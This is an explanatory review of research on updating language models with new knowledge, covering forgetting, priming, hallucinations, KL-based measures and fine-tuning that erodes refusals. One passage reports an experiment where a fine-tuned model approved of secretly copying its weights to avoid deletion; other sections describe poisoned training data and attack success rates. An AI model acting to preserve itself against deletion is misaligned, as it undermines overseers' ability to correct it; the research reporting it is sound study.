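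Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained six open models with one to eight billion weights on educational web pages from after each model's original training cutoff. They then tested the models on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news. Five of the six models improved on events after the cutoff, and the average F1 score rose by 0.043. Five of the six also improved on events before the cutoff, with an average rise of 0.027. Across thirteen general tests, no model's average score changed by more than 0.01.

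Öncel and colleagues attribute the lack of forgetting mainly to repeated pages in the web data. Only 30–40% of the addresses in a new snapshot are new. The crawler has visited the rest before, so the model gets some replay without anyone arranging it. That can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues' snapshots also repeated pages from month to month. However, Li and colleagues updated their model 113 times, while Öncel and colleagues updated theirs once.

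The averages hide many changes in individual answers. On true-or-false questions about older events, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell by only 0.3 percentage points, but it got 8.5% of the questions wrong that it had previously got right, and 8.2% right that it had previously got wrong. Some of this is probably guesswork, since a model that doesn't know an answer may flip between true and false after any update. On multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses are rarer, the loss was 3.7%. Finding these losses requires comparing the two versions question by question.

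It's also unclear how much of the improvement was new knowledge. Öncel and colleagues wrote further questions from pages published after their training data ended, so the models couldn't have read about those events. Scores still rose by 0.028 on average. The test was meant to rule out memorised articles, and it does that well, but it also suggests that a good part of the gain came from getting better at this kind of question.

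### A new fact in unrelated answers

Facts that a model learns can turn up where they don't belong. Sun and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a dataset called Outlandish to measure this. Its 1,320 short texts, written by the model Gemini 1.5 Pro, range from plain truths to scrambled words. Each contains one of twelve keywords, each the name of a colour, place, job or food. One text starts with hurricanes and ends by claiming that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion.

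The researchers ran a separate experiment for each text. They inserted it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training, then gave the model unrelated sentences on the same theme to complete. After training on the vermilion text, the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming and score it as

S = average of [ P_after(keyword | sentence) / P_before(keyword | sentence) ]

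where the average covers all the test sentences. A score of 1 means no change. Since the score is a ratio, a high value can still describe a rare mistake. If the chance of "vermilion" rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the score is 100. But the models did write the keywords more often, sometimes in place of answers that they had previously given with high confidence.

The amount of priming was predictable before training. Of the measurements Sun and colleagues tried, including the text's length and difficulty, the best predictor was the probability that the original model gave to the keyword where it appeared in the text. Priming was common when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was very little above that. The relationship held for the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama model families. It appeared after just three exposures to a text, even with twenty batches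 between them.

Before changing any weights, developers can therefore run the current model on the planned training text and flag the places where it gives an important word a very low probability. News will often be flagged, because the name of an unexpected election winner is the sort of improbable word that primes. Someone also has to decide which words are important, as the researchers did in advance for Outlandish.

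Sun and colleagues found two remedies. One is to expand the text so that it leads up to the surprising word, such as "vermilion", through intermediate descriptions that make the word more probable when it appears. On the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, this reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama. The result also supports the idea that improbability causes priming rather than merely accompanying it.

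For the other remedy, Sun and colleagues discarded the largest 8% of the weight changes and kept the rest. Researchers who want to simplify an update normally do the opposite and keep only the largest changes. In PaLM 2, priming fell by a median of 96%, while the model still learned the text and predicted Wikipedia articles as well as before. The researchers don't know why this works. They also can't fully explain priming, which rose together with memorisation in PaLM 2 but not in the other two model families. Nearly all the experiments taught the model one text at a time, whereas a real update contains millions.

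### Worse answers about familiar facts

Teaching a model new facts can also make it worse at using old ones. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, about 2,000 of them, so they knew which facts were familiar to it.

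The researchers then fine-tuned the model to answer questions. In the baseline version, all the training questions were about familiar people. Each of four other versions used unfamiliar people for one kind of question, such as those about birth years. The invented people in the test questions were all familiar to the model but absent from the fine-tuning data, so a wrong answer meant the model had failed to use something it had already been taught. A further test used real facts from Wikidata, and the baseline scored 19.9% on it.

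| Kind of fact replaced by unfamiliar ones | Baseline accuracy on that kind | Accuracy after replacement | Accuracy on real facts after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% | 16.8% |
| Subject studied | 51.9% | 24.4% | 16.5% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% | 14.3% |

Accuracy on the affected kind fell by more than half each time. Dang and colleagues treat these wrong answers as hallucinations, plausible statements that the model made up. They trace the problem to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs different parts of its input. After training on unfamiliar people, the model gave less weight to the name in the question and relied more on the words around it. This may be because an unfamiliar name gives no clue to the answer. Accuracy recovered substantially when the researchers added a penalty that kept the attention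 layers' output close to its original state.

The damage depended more on wording than on meaning. In a related experiment on reasoning questions, accuracy fell by 25.6% on the task with the unfamiliar facts, by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words. A tester who picks questions by subject could easily miss most of this damage. After an update full of sentences such as "X is the new head of Y", the tester should also ask about long-serving heads of other organisations, using the same wording.

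Dang and colleagues trained a model on unfamiliar facts and then finished with familiar ones, which made up 20% of the data. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts. Mixing the familiar facts evenly through the training worked less well. Finishing with them also helped restore accuracy on kinds of fact that the familiar examples didn't cover, so the model wasn't simply relearning the answers.

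This may also help to explain why Öncel and colleagues saw so little harm. Ordinary web pages mix new facts with many familiar ones, whereas Dang and colleagues' worst results came from training in which one kind of fact was entirely new. Continued pretraining can still do harm, however. When Dang and colleagues used it to teach the unfamiliar birth years, accuracy on familiar ones fell only from 65.5% to 56.0% with their usual settings. With batches of one example instead of sixteen, and so many more weight changes, accuracy was 1.9%, compared with 41.9% for a model trained in the same way on familiar facts. They suspect that the harm depends on the number of weight changes, which would be a problem for a system that updates itself in many small steps. They repeated their main experiments on models of up to 32 billion weights, but none near the size of a leading commercial model.

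### When the old answer survives

Even a successful update can leave the outdated fact in the model. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures an imaginary disease. Once a model had learned the facts, the researchers rewrote every training sentence with a new answer and continued training.

The models then gave the new answer when asked an open question, and almost never the old one. But when asked whether the old answer was correct, they still said yes, as they did for the new one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. They point out that the training never included a statement that the old answer was now wrong. Real news often leaves this out too. For example, an article about a new chief executive may not mention the previous one.

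A tester who asks only "Who runs the company?" would record this update as a complete success. To catch the problem, the tester also has to ask whether the former chief executive still runs it. Users often ask leading questions like this, and the model's answer may confirm an outdated belief.

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two flagship model families of the time, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. They asked the models whether a song had held a certain position in a given week on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, because the models could simply confuse nearby dates, and because nobody outside the companies knows the order in which the models learned the charts.

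### Training on things that aren't true

A model that learns from new web pages will learn some falsehoods. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining several models on passages about well-established facts, after falsifying some of the passages, for example by calling a hockey puck a ball. When 10% of the passages were false, the models switched to the false answer on 21–28% of the questions. When 50% were false, most of the models switched on more than 60%. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. The passages all concerned a small set of facts, so the falsehoods were much more concentrated than in an ordinary web crawl. But someone trying to change a model's answer on one obscure subject might be able to produce a similar concentration.

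Training a model on false claims may also blur its general distinction between true and false. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used a probe, a simple formula that estimates from a network's internal activity whether the model treats a statement as true. Before training, the probe's average score for Llama-3 8B was 0.90 on plainly true statements and 0.02 on plainly false ones. After training on one of three false claims, such as bad advice on baking cakes, the average for unrelated true statements fell to between 0.70 and 0.83. Two sets of ordinary conversations caused no such fall, but a set of mathematics problems lowered the average to 0.80, so training on an unfamiliar kind of text may be enough to cause it. The test used only 40 statements.

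A new fact can also affect how a model acts. In a small experiment in 2026, a researcher generated about 6,900 documents set in 2027, in which a fictional group of scientists concludes that certain advanced language models are moral persons, with interests that others ought to respect. The researcher fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on these documents, then asked the original and fine-tuned models 50 questions about an AI that had taken bitcoin from its user as payment for degrading work. The fine-tuned model sided with the AI in 38% of its answers, while the original almost never did.

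Another model then held long conversations with both versions in seven scenarios, usually five times each. When discussing the welfare of AI systems, the fine-tuned model described itself as a moral person, although the fictional finding covered only eleven future systems. In one conversation it approved of secretly copying its own weights to another server to avoid deletion, but said that disabling a shutdown would be wrong. In five workplace scenarios, including one where it could use blackmail to prevent its own shutdown, it behaved much like the original. The seventh scenario was hard to interpret because the fine-tuned model kept inventing the results of software commands.

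This result comes from one model, one invented finding and a handful of conversations. The model that graded the conversations also marked the fine-tuned version down for insisting that the fictional scientists existed. The comparison was with the original model, not one fine-tuned on another invented finding, so part of the difference could come from fine-tuning itself.

The experiment also doesn't show that the model's values changed in any deep sense. A model that already favoured protecting persons, and then learned that it was one, would give different answers with the same values. This distinction may not matter much to someone deciding whether to release an updated model, since its behaviour differs either way. The pattern of results matters more, because reviewers who used only the five workplace scenarios would have found almost nothing, and few developers would think to interview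 a model about its moral status after what seemed to be a general knowledge update.

### Whether retrieval avoids these problems

Changing the weights has so many side effects that it seems better to leave them alone and give the model the right document when it needs one. Sun and colleagues found good evidence for this when they placed each Outlandish text in the model's input instead of training on it. The link between an improbable keyword and priming was much weaker, though still visible for a few words. A bad document is also easier to remove than a bad fact in the weights.

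But the outdated fact is still in the weights, and the model has to follow the document instead. According to *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025), earlier studies found that models can follow a supplied text that contradicts their memory if it is coherent and unambiguous. In the paper's own tests, where facts changed repeatedly and new information accumulated alongside old, the models had difficulty resolving the conflicts. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) re-examines two earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether supplied text overrides outdated facts.

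When a question takes several steps to answer, a model may settle on the wrong date early in its reasoning and carry it through to the end. *M-TRACE*, by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, calls this "time-anchor drift". Suppose someone asks where the head of a company studied, and the search returns an up-to-date article about the company. If the model assumes it is still the year its training ended, it may pick the previous head and correctly report that person's university. The answer can then be wrong even though every later step is sound. A tester who checks only whether the search found the right article wouldn't notice the error.

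Retrieval also depends on the ability that Davidson and colleagues found to be unreliable after an update. A search may return one page with the old answer and one with the new, and a model that accepts both has no good basis for choosing between them. Davidson and colleagues didn't test retrieval, but they note that it needs this kind of judgement and that language models write a growing share of the pages it finds.

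Supplying a text can change a model's behaviour as well as its answers. In the experiment on moral status, the researcher also gave the original model a summary of the fictional finding in its input, without any training. On the questions about the stolen bitcoin, this version sided with the AI even more often than the fine-tuned one. The effect would presumably disappear once the summary was removed, which is an advantage over fine-tuning. But while the summary is there, testing the model without it gives little idea of how the whole system will behave. Tests therefore need to include the supplied documents, which may change every day.

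Retrieval can help only if the system runs a search. A coding assistant that learned last year's version of a library may write an outdated command without looking anything up, because nothing in the request suggests that the command has changed.

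## Measuring how much a model forgets

Old tests reveal forgetting only in the abilities they cover, so developers would like a single measurement, taken during the update, that indicates how much else the model is forgetting. The leading candidate is KL divergence from the starting model, but the evidence for it is mixed.

### Why a training step can undo an old skill

Training scores a model's errors on a batch of examples with a number called the loss. It then computes the gradient, a list of slopes that give the change in the loss for a small rise in each weight, and moves every weight slightly downhill. If *g*_new is the gradient on new examples, *g*_old the gradient on old ones and η the step size, one step changes the old loss by roughly

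−η (*g*_new · *g*_old)

where the dot means multiplying the two slopes for each weight and adding up the results. Take a network with two weights and a step size of 0.1. If the slopes are (2, 1) on the new data and (−3, 1) on the old, the step moves the weights by (−0.2, −0.1). The new loss falls by about 0.5 and the old loss rises by about 0.5.

Once a network has fully learned the old task, its loss on that task is near a minimum, where the slopes are close to zero. Small changes to the weights do little harm at first, but the damage grows with roughly the square of the distance moved, and fastest for the weights along which the loss curves most sharply.

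### Replay and elastic weight consolidation

In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) accepted that replay prevents forgetting but considered it impractical for a long series of tasks, because the store of old examples would have to grow with the number of tasks.

Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation, stores no old examples. It records the weights θ* that the network had after task A, along with an importance *F* for each one. While the network learns task B, training minimises

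loss on B + (λ/2) Σ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

The sum runs over all the weights, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the penalty if its importance is 4, but only 0.0125 if its importance is 0.1. Training can therefore change unimportant weights almost freely. The importance comes from the Fisher information, which near the minimum of task A's loss equals the curvature of that loss, so the penalty approximates the damage to task A. But the penalty treats each weight separately and ignores damage that depends on two weights moving together.

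The method relies on large networks performing equally well with many different weight settings, so a good solution for task B probably exists near the one for task A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, creating each new task by rearranging the pixels of every image in the same new order. Plain training forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally left the network too little freedom to learn new tasks. Scaling the penalty by each weight's importance to earlier tasks let the network learn many tasks with only a modest rise in errors.

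They also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game up to a maximum of 1 for human-level play. Agents without the penalty never reached a total of 1 across the ten games, while agents with it learned several games. These agents also replayed recent experience within each game, so the penalty and replay worked together. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and found that the penalty greatly reduced forgetting but made learning new tasks slightly harder.

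### RL's Razor

Both remedies need examples or importance scores from the old tasks, but a language model has no complete list of its old tasks. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a way to predict forgetting from the new task alone.

They compared two ways of training a model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers from another source. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the current version of the model writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same question. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

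The researchers trained the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation. The answers to imitate came from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the language model on six unrelated benchmarks, covering subjects such as general knowledge and programming, and the robot model on opening a drawer. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that each method achieved.

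With reinforcement learning, scores on the old tests stayed nearly flat as the model improved at the new task. With supervised fine-tuning, the model reached similar scores on the new task, but its scores on the old tests fell considerably. They fell most when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp decline.

The researchers needed hundreds of complete training runs to find out what predicted the losses, so they built a much smaller experiment. They trained a simple network to sort pictures of clothing and to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. In the digit task, any digit of the correct parity counted as a correct output, so "2" was correct for a picture of an 8. They then trained the network further on digits only and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

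They fitted a curve to each candidate measurement and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(original‖updated), on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(updated‖original), on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another distance between output probabilities | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
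| Change in the network's internal activity | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights, unweighted | 0.34 |

The 0.96 therefore comes from a small network sorting images, and the figure for the language models was 0.71. The best predictor is the divergence with the original model first, the reverse of the order in the earlier refusal example. In this order, the divergence becomes very large if the updated model has almost stopped giving an answer that the original often gave.

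The researchers also tested whether reducing the divergence would reduce forgetting. For the digit task, they calculated which correct labels required the smallest KL change. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, a model trained to imitate the outputs of a reinforcement-learned model matched its trade-off. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore seems to come from which answers the model learns to give, so supervised training on suitable answers can have the same advantage.

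Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal say they can't explain why a large shift on the new task damages old abilities. They don't know whether the relationship holds for the largest models or for a wider range of generative tasks, and they didn't study the common kind of reinforcement learning that trains on slightly outdated outputs. They did repeat supervised fine-tuning with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, and the larger models didn't have a better trade-off.

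### Why on-policy training stays closer

Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%, and both A and B are correct. On-policy training samples these answers and rewards A and B. If it removes C and keeps the other two in proportion, the model ends up giving A 86% of the time and B 14%. If the model instead learns from a textbook that always answers B, it ends up giving B every time. Both updated models are always right, but KL(updated‖original) is ln(1/0.7) ≈ 0.36 nats for the first and ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30 for the second.

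Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove a general version of this. With a right-or-wrong reward and certain mathematical conditions on the set of available models, policy gradient training converges to the always-correct model with the smallest KL(updated‖original). Neural networks don't generally meet those conditions, and the measure that best predicted forgetting was the reverse, KL(original‖updated). The theorem therefore explains why this training tends to stay close to the original model, but doesn't guarantee that it will for any actual model.

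Reinforcement learning also differs from imitation by discouraging wrong answers. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry task and found that training on the model's own current outputs was what reduced forgetting. A reinforcement learning method that ignored wrong answers still caused little forgetting, while an imitation-style method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

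### How well KL predicts forgetting elsewhere

Chen, Razin and colleagues at Princeton (2025) reached a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning in *Retaining by Doing*, but found a weaker link with KL. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion weights on instruction following, general knowledge and an arithmetic puzzle. When Llama 3.1 8B learned the puzzle by imitating a larger model, it gained 25.5 percentage points and lost an average of 36.4 on other tasks. With GRPO it gained 60.4 and lost nothing. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting in most cases, so the penalty doesn't explain the result.

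Across the models, methods and tasks tested, the correlation between KL(original‖updated) and forgetting was only 0.52. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, reinforcement learning on the puzzle gave a KL of 34.9 and lowered scores on other tasks by 0.9 points, while fine-tuning on general-knowledge questions gave a KL of 3.0 and lowered them by 14.0 points. A KL limit of 10 would have blocked the first update, which did little harm, and allowed the second. Differences between the tasks, such as the length of a typical answer, may explain part of this, but they don't help a developer who wants one limit for every update.

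The general-knowledge fine-tuning used correct answers that the model itself had written before training began. By the argument about A, B and C, learning those answers should have required only a small change to the model. But training repeatedly on a fixed set of examples can change a model more than necessary. Chen and colleagues found that collecting fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of the forgetting and took less computation than collecting them at every step.

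In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that KL should be measured on the new task only if that task resembles the old ones. They trained image-and-text models on five recent tasks, including navigation and questions about financial charts, and found catastrophic forgetting even with reinforcement learning. They suggest that earlier studies may have missed it because some used datasets that were several years older than the model and could have been in its original training data.

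They also prove a limit on forgetting, using KL(old‖new) averaged over each token of the old model's answers to old-task questions:

change in average score ≤ *B* √(*H* · KL / 2)

Here *B* is the range of possible scores and *H* is the maximum length of an answer in tokens. If scores run from 0 to 1 and answers have up to 200 tokens, a KL of 0.0001 nats guarantees that the score changes by at most 0.1. At 0.01 nats the limit is 1, the full range of scores, so the guarantee is useful only when the KL is very small. Checking it also requires questions from the old task.

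One remedy, derived from elastic weight consolidation, identifies the weights that changed most during earlier tasks and penalises changing them again. It reduced forgetting at three model sizes without any stored examples.

Text-only models seem less affected. *CFA* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on text caused only a little forgetting, and that one small Qwen model refused the same share of harmful requests afterwards. In models that also process images, the losses could be severe without appearing in the usual reports.

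### Losses hidden by a rising average

Reinforcement learning can also make a model forget what it learned earlier in the same training run. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) studied this on a fixed set of problems. GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same problem, so a problem that the model always solves or always fails provides no signal. The problems it can learn from therefore change as it improves. Once the model always solves a problem, training does not reinforce the solution again until the model starts to fail. If the model can no longer solve the problem even occasionally, GRPO has no correct answer to reinforce.

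Shen and colleagues measure forgetting with two quantities. Attained gain is the average rise from each problem's initial success rate to its best so far, and unrecovered loss is the average fall from that best to the current rate. The overall improvement is attained gain minus unrecovered loss, so the average success rate can rise even when unrecovered loss is large.

To isolate the effect of order, they collected successful answers from a reinforcement learning run and used them for supervised training, once in their original order and once shuffled. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B on programming problems, in percentage points except for the last column:

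| Order of examples | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss | Overall gain | Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.8 | 12.4 | 29.4 | 71.2% |
| Shuffled | 37.5 | 4.3 | 33.2 | 77.6% |

The original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and subject tested. A developer can't shuffle answers that the model hasn't written yet, but can replay earlier successful answers alongside new ones. In reinforcement learning itself, replay reduced forgetting, kept the model able to solve a wider range of problems, and matched or improved its final success rate.

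### Teaching a model with its own better-informed answers

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, which a news article doesn't provide. Self-distillation is meant to keep the benefit of on-policy training without a score. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the same model acts as both student and teacher. The student is given only a question, while the teacher is also given a worked example. The student writes an answer, and training moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's.

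On a tool-use task, the model succeeded 42% of the time without an example and every time with one. The teacher's outputs were 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the examples with ordinary fine-tuning. When one model learned three skills in sequence, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills, while with ordinary fine-tuning, performance on each skill fell as soon as training moved to the next.

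The method also worked for new facts. After training on material about natural disasters in 2025, the model got every detail right in 89% of its answers, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers and 9% for continued pretraining on the articles. On questions that only hinted at the new facts, the figures were 98%, 80% and 7%. But self-distillation needed about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. It also did worse than fine-tuning with a three-billion-weight model, which couldn't learn enough from the examples to be a good teacher. Self-distillation didn't prevent all forgetting, and the student sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text…" from its teacher, even though it hadn't been given a text.

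*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) applies a related idea directly to documents. A frozen copy of the model predicts a sentence given all the preceding text, and the model being trained learns to make the same prediction without that text. Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen 2.5 7B on new documents lowered its scores by nearly 15 points in instruction following and over 25 in mathematics, while this method kept both losses below 5.

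They also found that ordinary fine-tuning did the most damage to the abilities that had improved most when the developer turned the original text predictor into a chatbot, with a correlation of about 0.9. Fine-tuning seemed to push the model back towards its earlier state. A developer who kept a checkpoint from before the chatbot training could compare it with the finished chatbot to see which abilities had improved most, and test those first.

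Self-distillation doesn't reliably prevent forgetting, though. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn, using a variant of self-distillation in which the teacher sees feedback or solutions. The model learned the early subjects faster than one trained with GRPO, scoring 56.4% in mathematics against 44.7%. But by the end, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4% and its tool-use score to 9.9%, while the GRPO model finished above its starting point in every category.

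Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of detail in the training signal. GRPO scores a whole answer, while the teacher supplies a target for every token, so the student also copies the teacher's mistakes and formatting habits. If the teacher is then updated to resemble the student, those habits can reinforce themselves. In a version with a quickly changing teacher, performance collapsed to near zero after the third subject. In training on mathematics only, replacing the teacher with a copy of the student every ten steps, and freezing it in between, gave a better average score than freezing it permanently or changing it at every step.

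### Testing every checkpoint of a personalised model

In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) tested KL as a routine check on models small enough to run on a laptop. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. They trained three models to classify central-bank statements, answer school science questions and solve arithmetic problems, in that order, with 500 examples of each. After each stage, they tested the checkpoint on all three tasks. They also measured KL(updated‖original) for only the first token of each answer, on a fixed reference set that they never used for training.

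| Model | KL after each stage (nats) | Average accuracy on the three tasks after each stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.02, 3.68, 8.02 | 52%, 44%, 32% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0.47, 0.37, 3.27 | 52%, 61%, 59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.49, 0.66, 3.80 | 54%, 58%, 49% |

The arithmetic stage raised KL the most in all three models and also made them worse at arithmetic. This may be because the training answers contained only the final number, which could teach a model to skip its working. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues saw this happen to a larger model, whose answers became shorter and less accurate after fine-tuning on short medical answers. A model that starts with a number instead of an explanation would also differ sharply from the original on its first token, so KL would be especially sensitive to this change.

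Across 18 checkpoints, including those from a second run with the tasks in reverse order, higher KL was associated with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.68). The correlation was −0.85 in the original order but only −0.29 in the reverse order, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with nine checkpoints. Paula and colleagues hope to use KL thresholds to trigger automatic rollbacks, but say the measure needs more validation first.

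In individual stages, a larger rise in KL did not always mean more forgetting. Qwen's KL rose by 2.9 nats in the arithmetic stage, yet it ended up slightly better on the two earlier tasks than when it first learned them. Gemma's KL rose by only 0.7 nats in the science stage, and its science score improved slightly, but its accuracy on central-bank statements fell from 55% to 31%. Rerunning the first task's test revealed that loss much more clearly than the small rise in KL did.

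## Fine-tuned models that stop refusing harmful requests

A model's refusals can weaken even when the new training data contains nothing harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca or Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary requests and answers. They then sent each model 330 requests for things that the developers' policies prohibit, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. The researchers suggested two possible causes, catastrophic forgetting of the safety training and a conflict between being helpful and avoiding harm, but didn't test either.

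In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on just 100 Alpaca examples, going through them five times. The share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4%.

The kind of data also matters. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. They counted refusals as weakened if the share of harmful requests a model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in all seven models in the main experiment, while fine-tuning on mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly did not. Runs with the same model and data but a different random seed typically differed by five points, and in one case by 26, so a good result for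 one fine-tuned model doesn't guarantee a good result for the next.

### Lost refusals as a forgetting problem

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) examined the first of the two suggested causes. They consider a company that sells fine-tuning as a service. The company trains a model to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tunes it on data a customer uploads and hosts the result, so it controls the training but not the data. If learning to refuse is treated as the first task and the customer's work as the second, the loss of refusals looks like catastrophic forgetting, and remedies for forgetting might prevent it.

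To test this, the researchers safety-trained Llama 2 7B themselves, using 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tuned it on solving mathematics problems, classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, or writing Python code. In the poisoned versions, 10% of the customer's examples were harmful requests with harmful answers. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a second model classified the answer as unsafe.

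Three of the remedies store no safety examples. Elastic weight consolidation protects the weights that mattered most for refusing. Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the network's last internal layer, measured on the customer's own examples. MagMax leaves training unchanged, then merges the versions of the model from before and after training on the customer's data, keeping each weight from whichever version moved it further from the base model.

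The other three methods use a small store of safety examples, equal to 5% of the customer's data. A-GEM uses them to correct the direction of each training step. In the earlier two-weight example, with slopes of (2, 1) on the new data and (−3, 1) on the old, A-GEM removes the conflicting part of the new gradient, which leaves (0.5, 1.5). A small step using this gradient still helps with the new task and leaves the old loss roughly unchanged. Refresh Learning replays the stored examples and adds a short unlearning step before each update. Dark experience replay (DER) replays the examples along with the original model's outputs for them.

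These are the attack success rates after fine-tuning, in percent:

| Method | Maths | Reviews | Code | Maths, poisoned | Reviews, poisoned | Code, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | – | – | – |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 | – | – | – |
| LwF | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
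| A-GEM | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | – | – | – |
| DER | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 |

DER was the best overall because it also preserved most of the task accuracy the customer wanted. On harmless data, it scored 22.0% in mathematics, compared with 24.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, and 94.4% on film reviews, compared with 95.4%. Refresh Learning was slightly safer but lost eight points on the reviews. Elastic weight consolidation cut the coding score from 20.7% to 8.5%.

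The LwF row needs some caution, since identical rates with and without poisoned data would be an odd coincidence. When Alssum and colleagues raised the poisoned share of the mathematics data to 20%, LwF's attack success rate rose to 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5%. They also tested Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B, but only on mathematics, where DER reduced the rate from 83.7% to 7.1% for Mistral and from 78.8% to 4.0% for Gemma.

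The 66% for ordinary fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems is much worse than anything Cao and colleagues found with problems from the same collection, where training on mathematics weakened refusals in only one model, OLMo-2-13B. Cao and colleagues started from finished chat models and trained on 1,600 examples once, whereas Alssum and colleagues started from base models with a fairly small amount of safety training and trained on 5,000 examples three times. Either difference could explain the gap. A more thoroughly trained model might therefore lose fewer of its refusals in ordinary fine-tuning, and benefit less from DER, than the table suggests.

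### How dark experience replay works

Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, designed DER for networks that learn from a changing stream of data. In the safety version, the company first runs its original model on a few hundred harmful requests. It stores each request *x* together with the model's logits *z*, the raw scores that the network gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. During the customer's fine-tuning, the company regularly runs the changing model on the stored requests too. If *h*(*x*) stands for the model's current logits, training minimises

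loss on the customer's data + α‖*z* − *h*(*x*)‖²

The double bars mean subtracting one list of scores from the other, squaring each difference and adding up the results. The number α sets how much the old behaviour counts relative to the new task.

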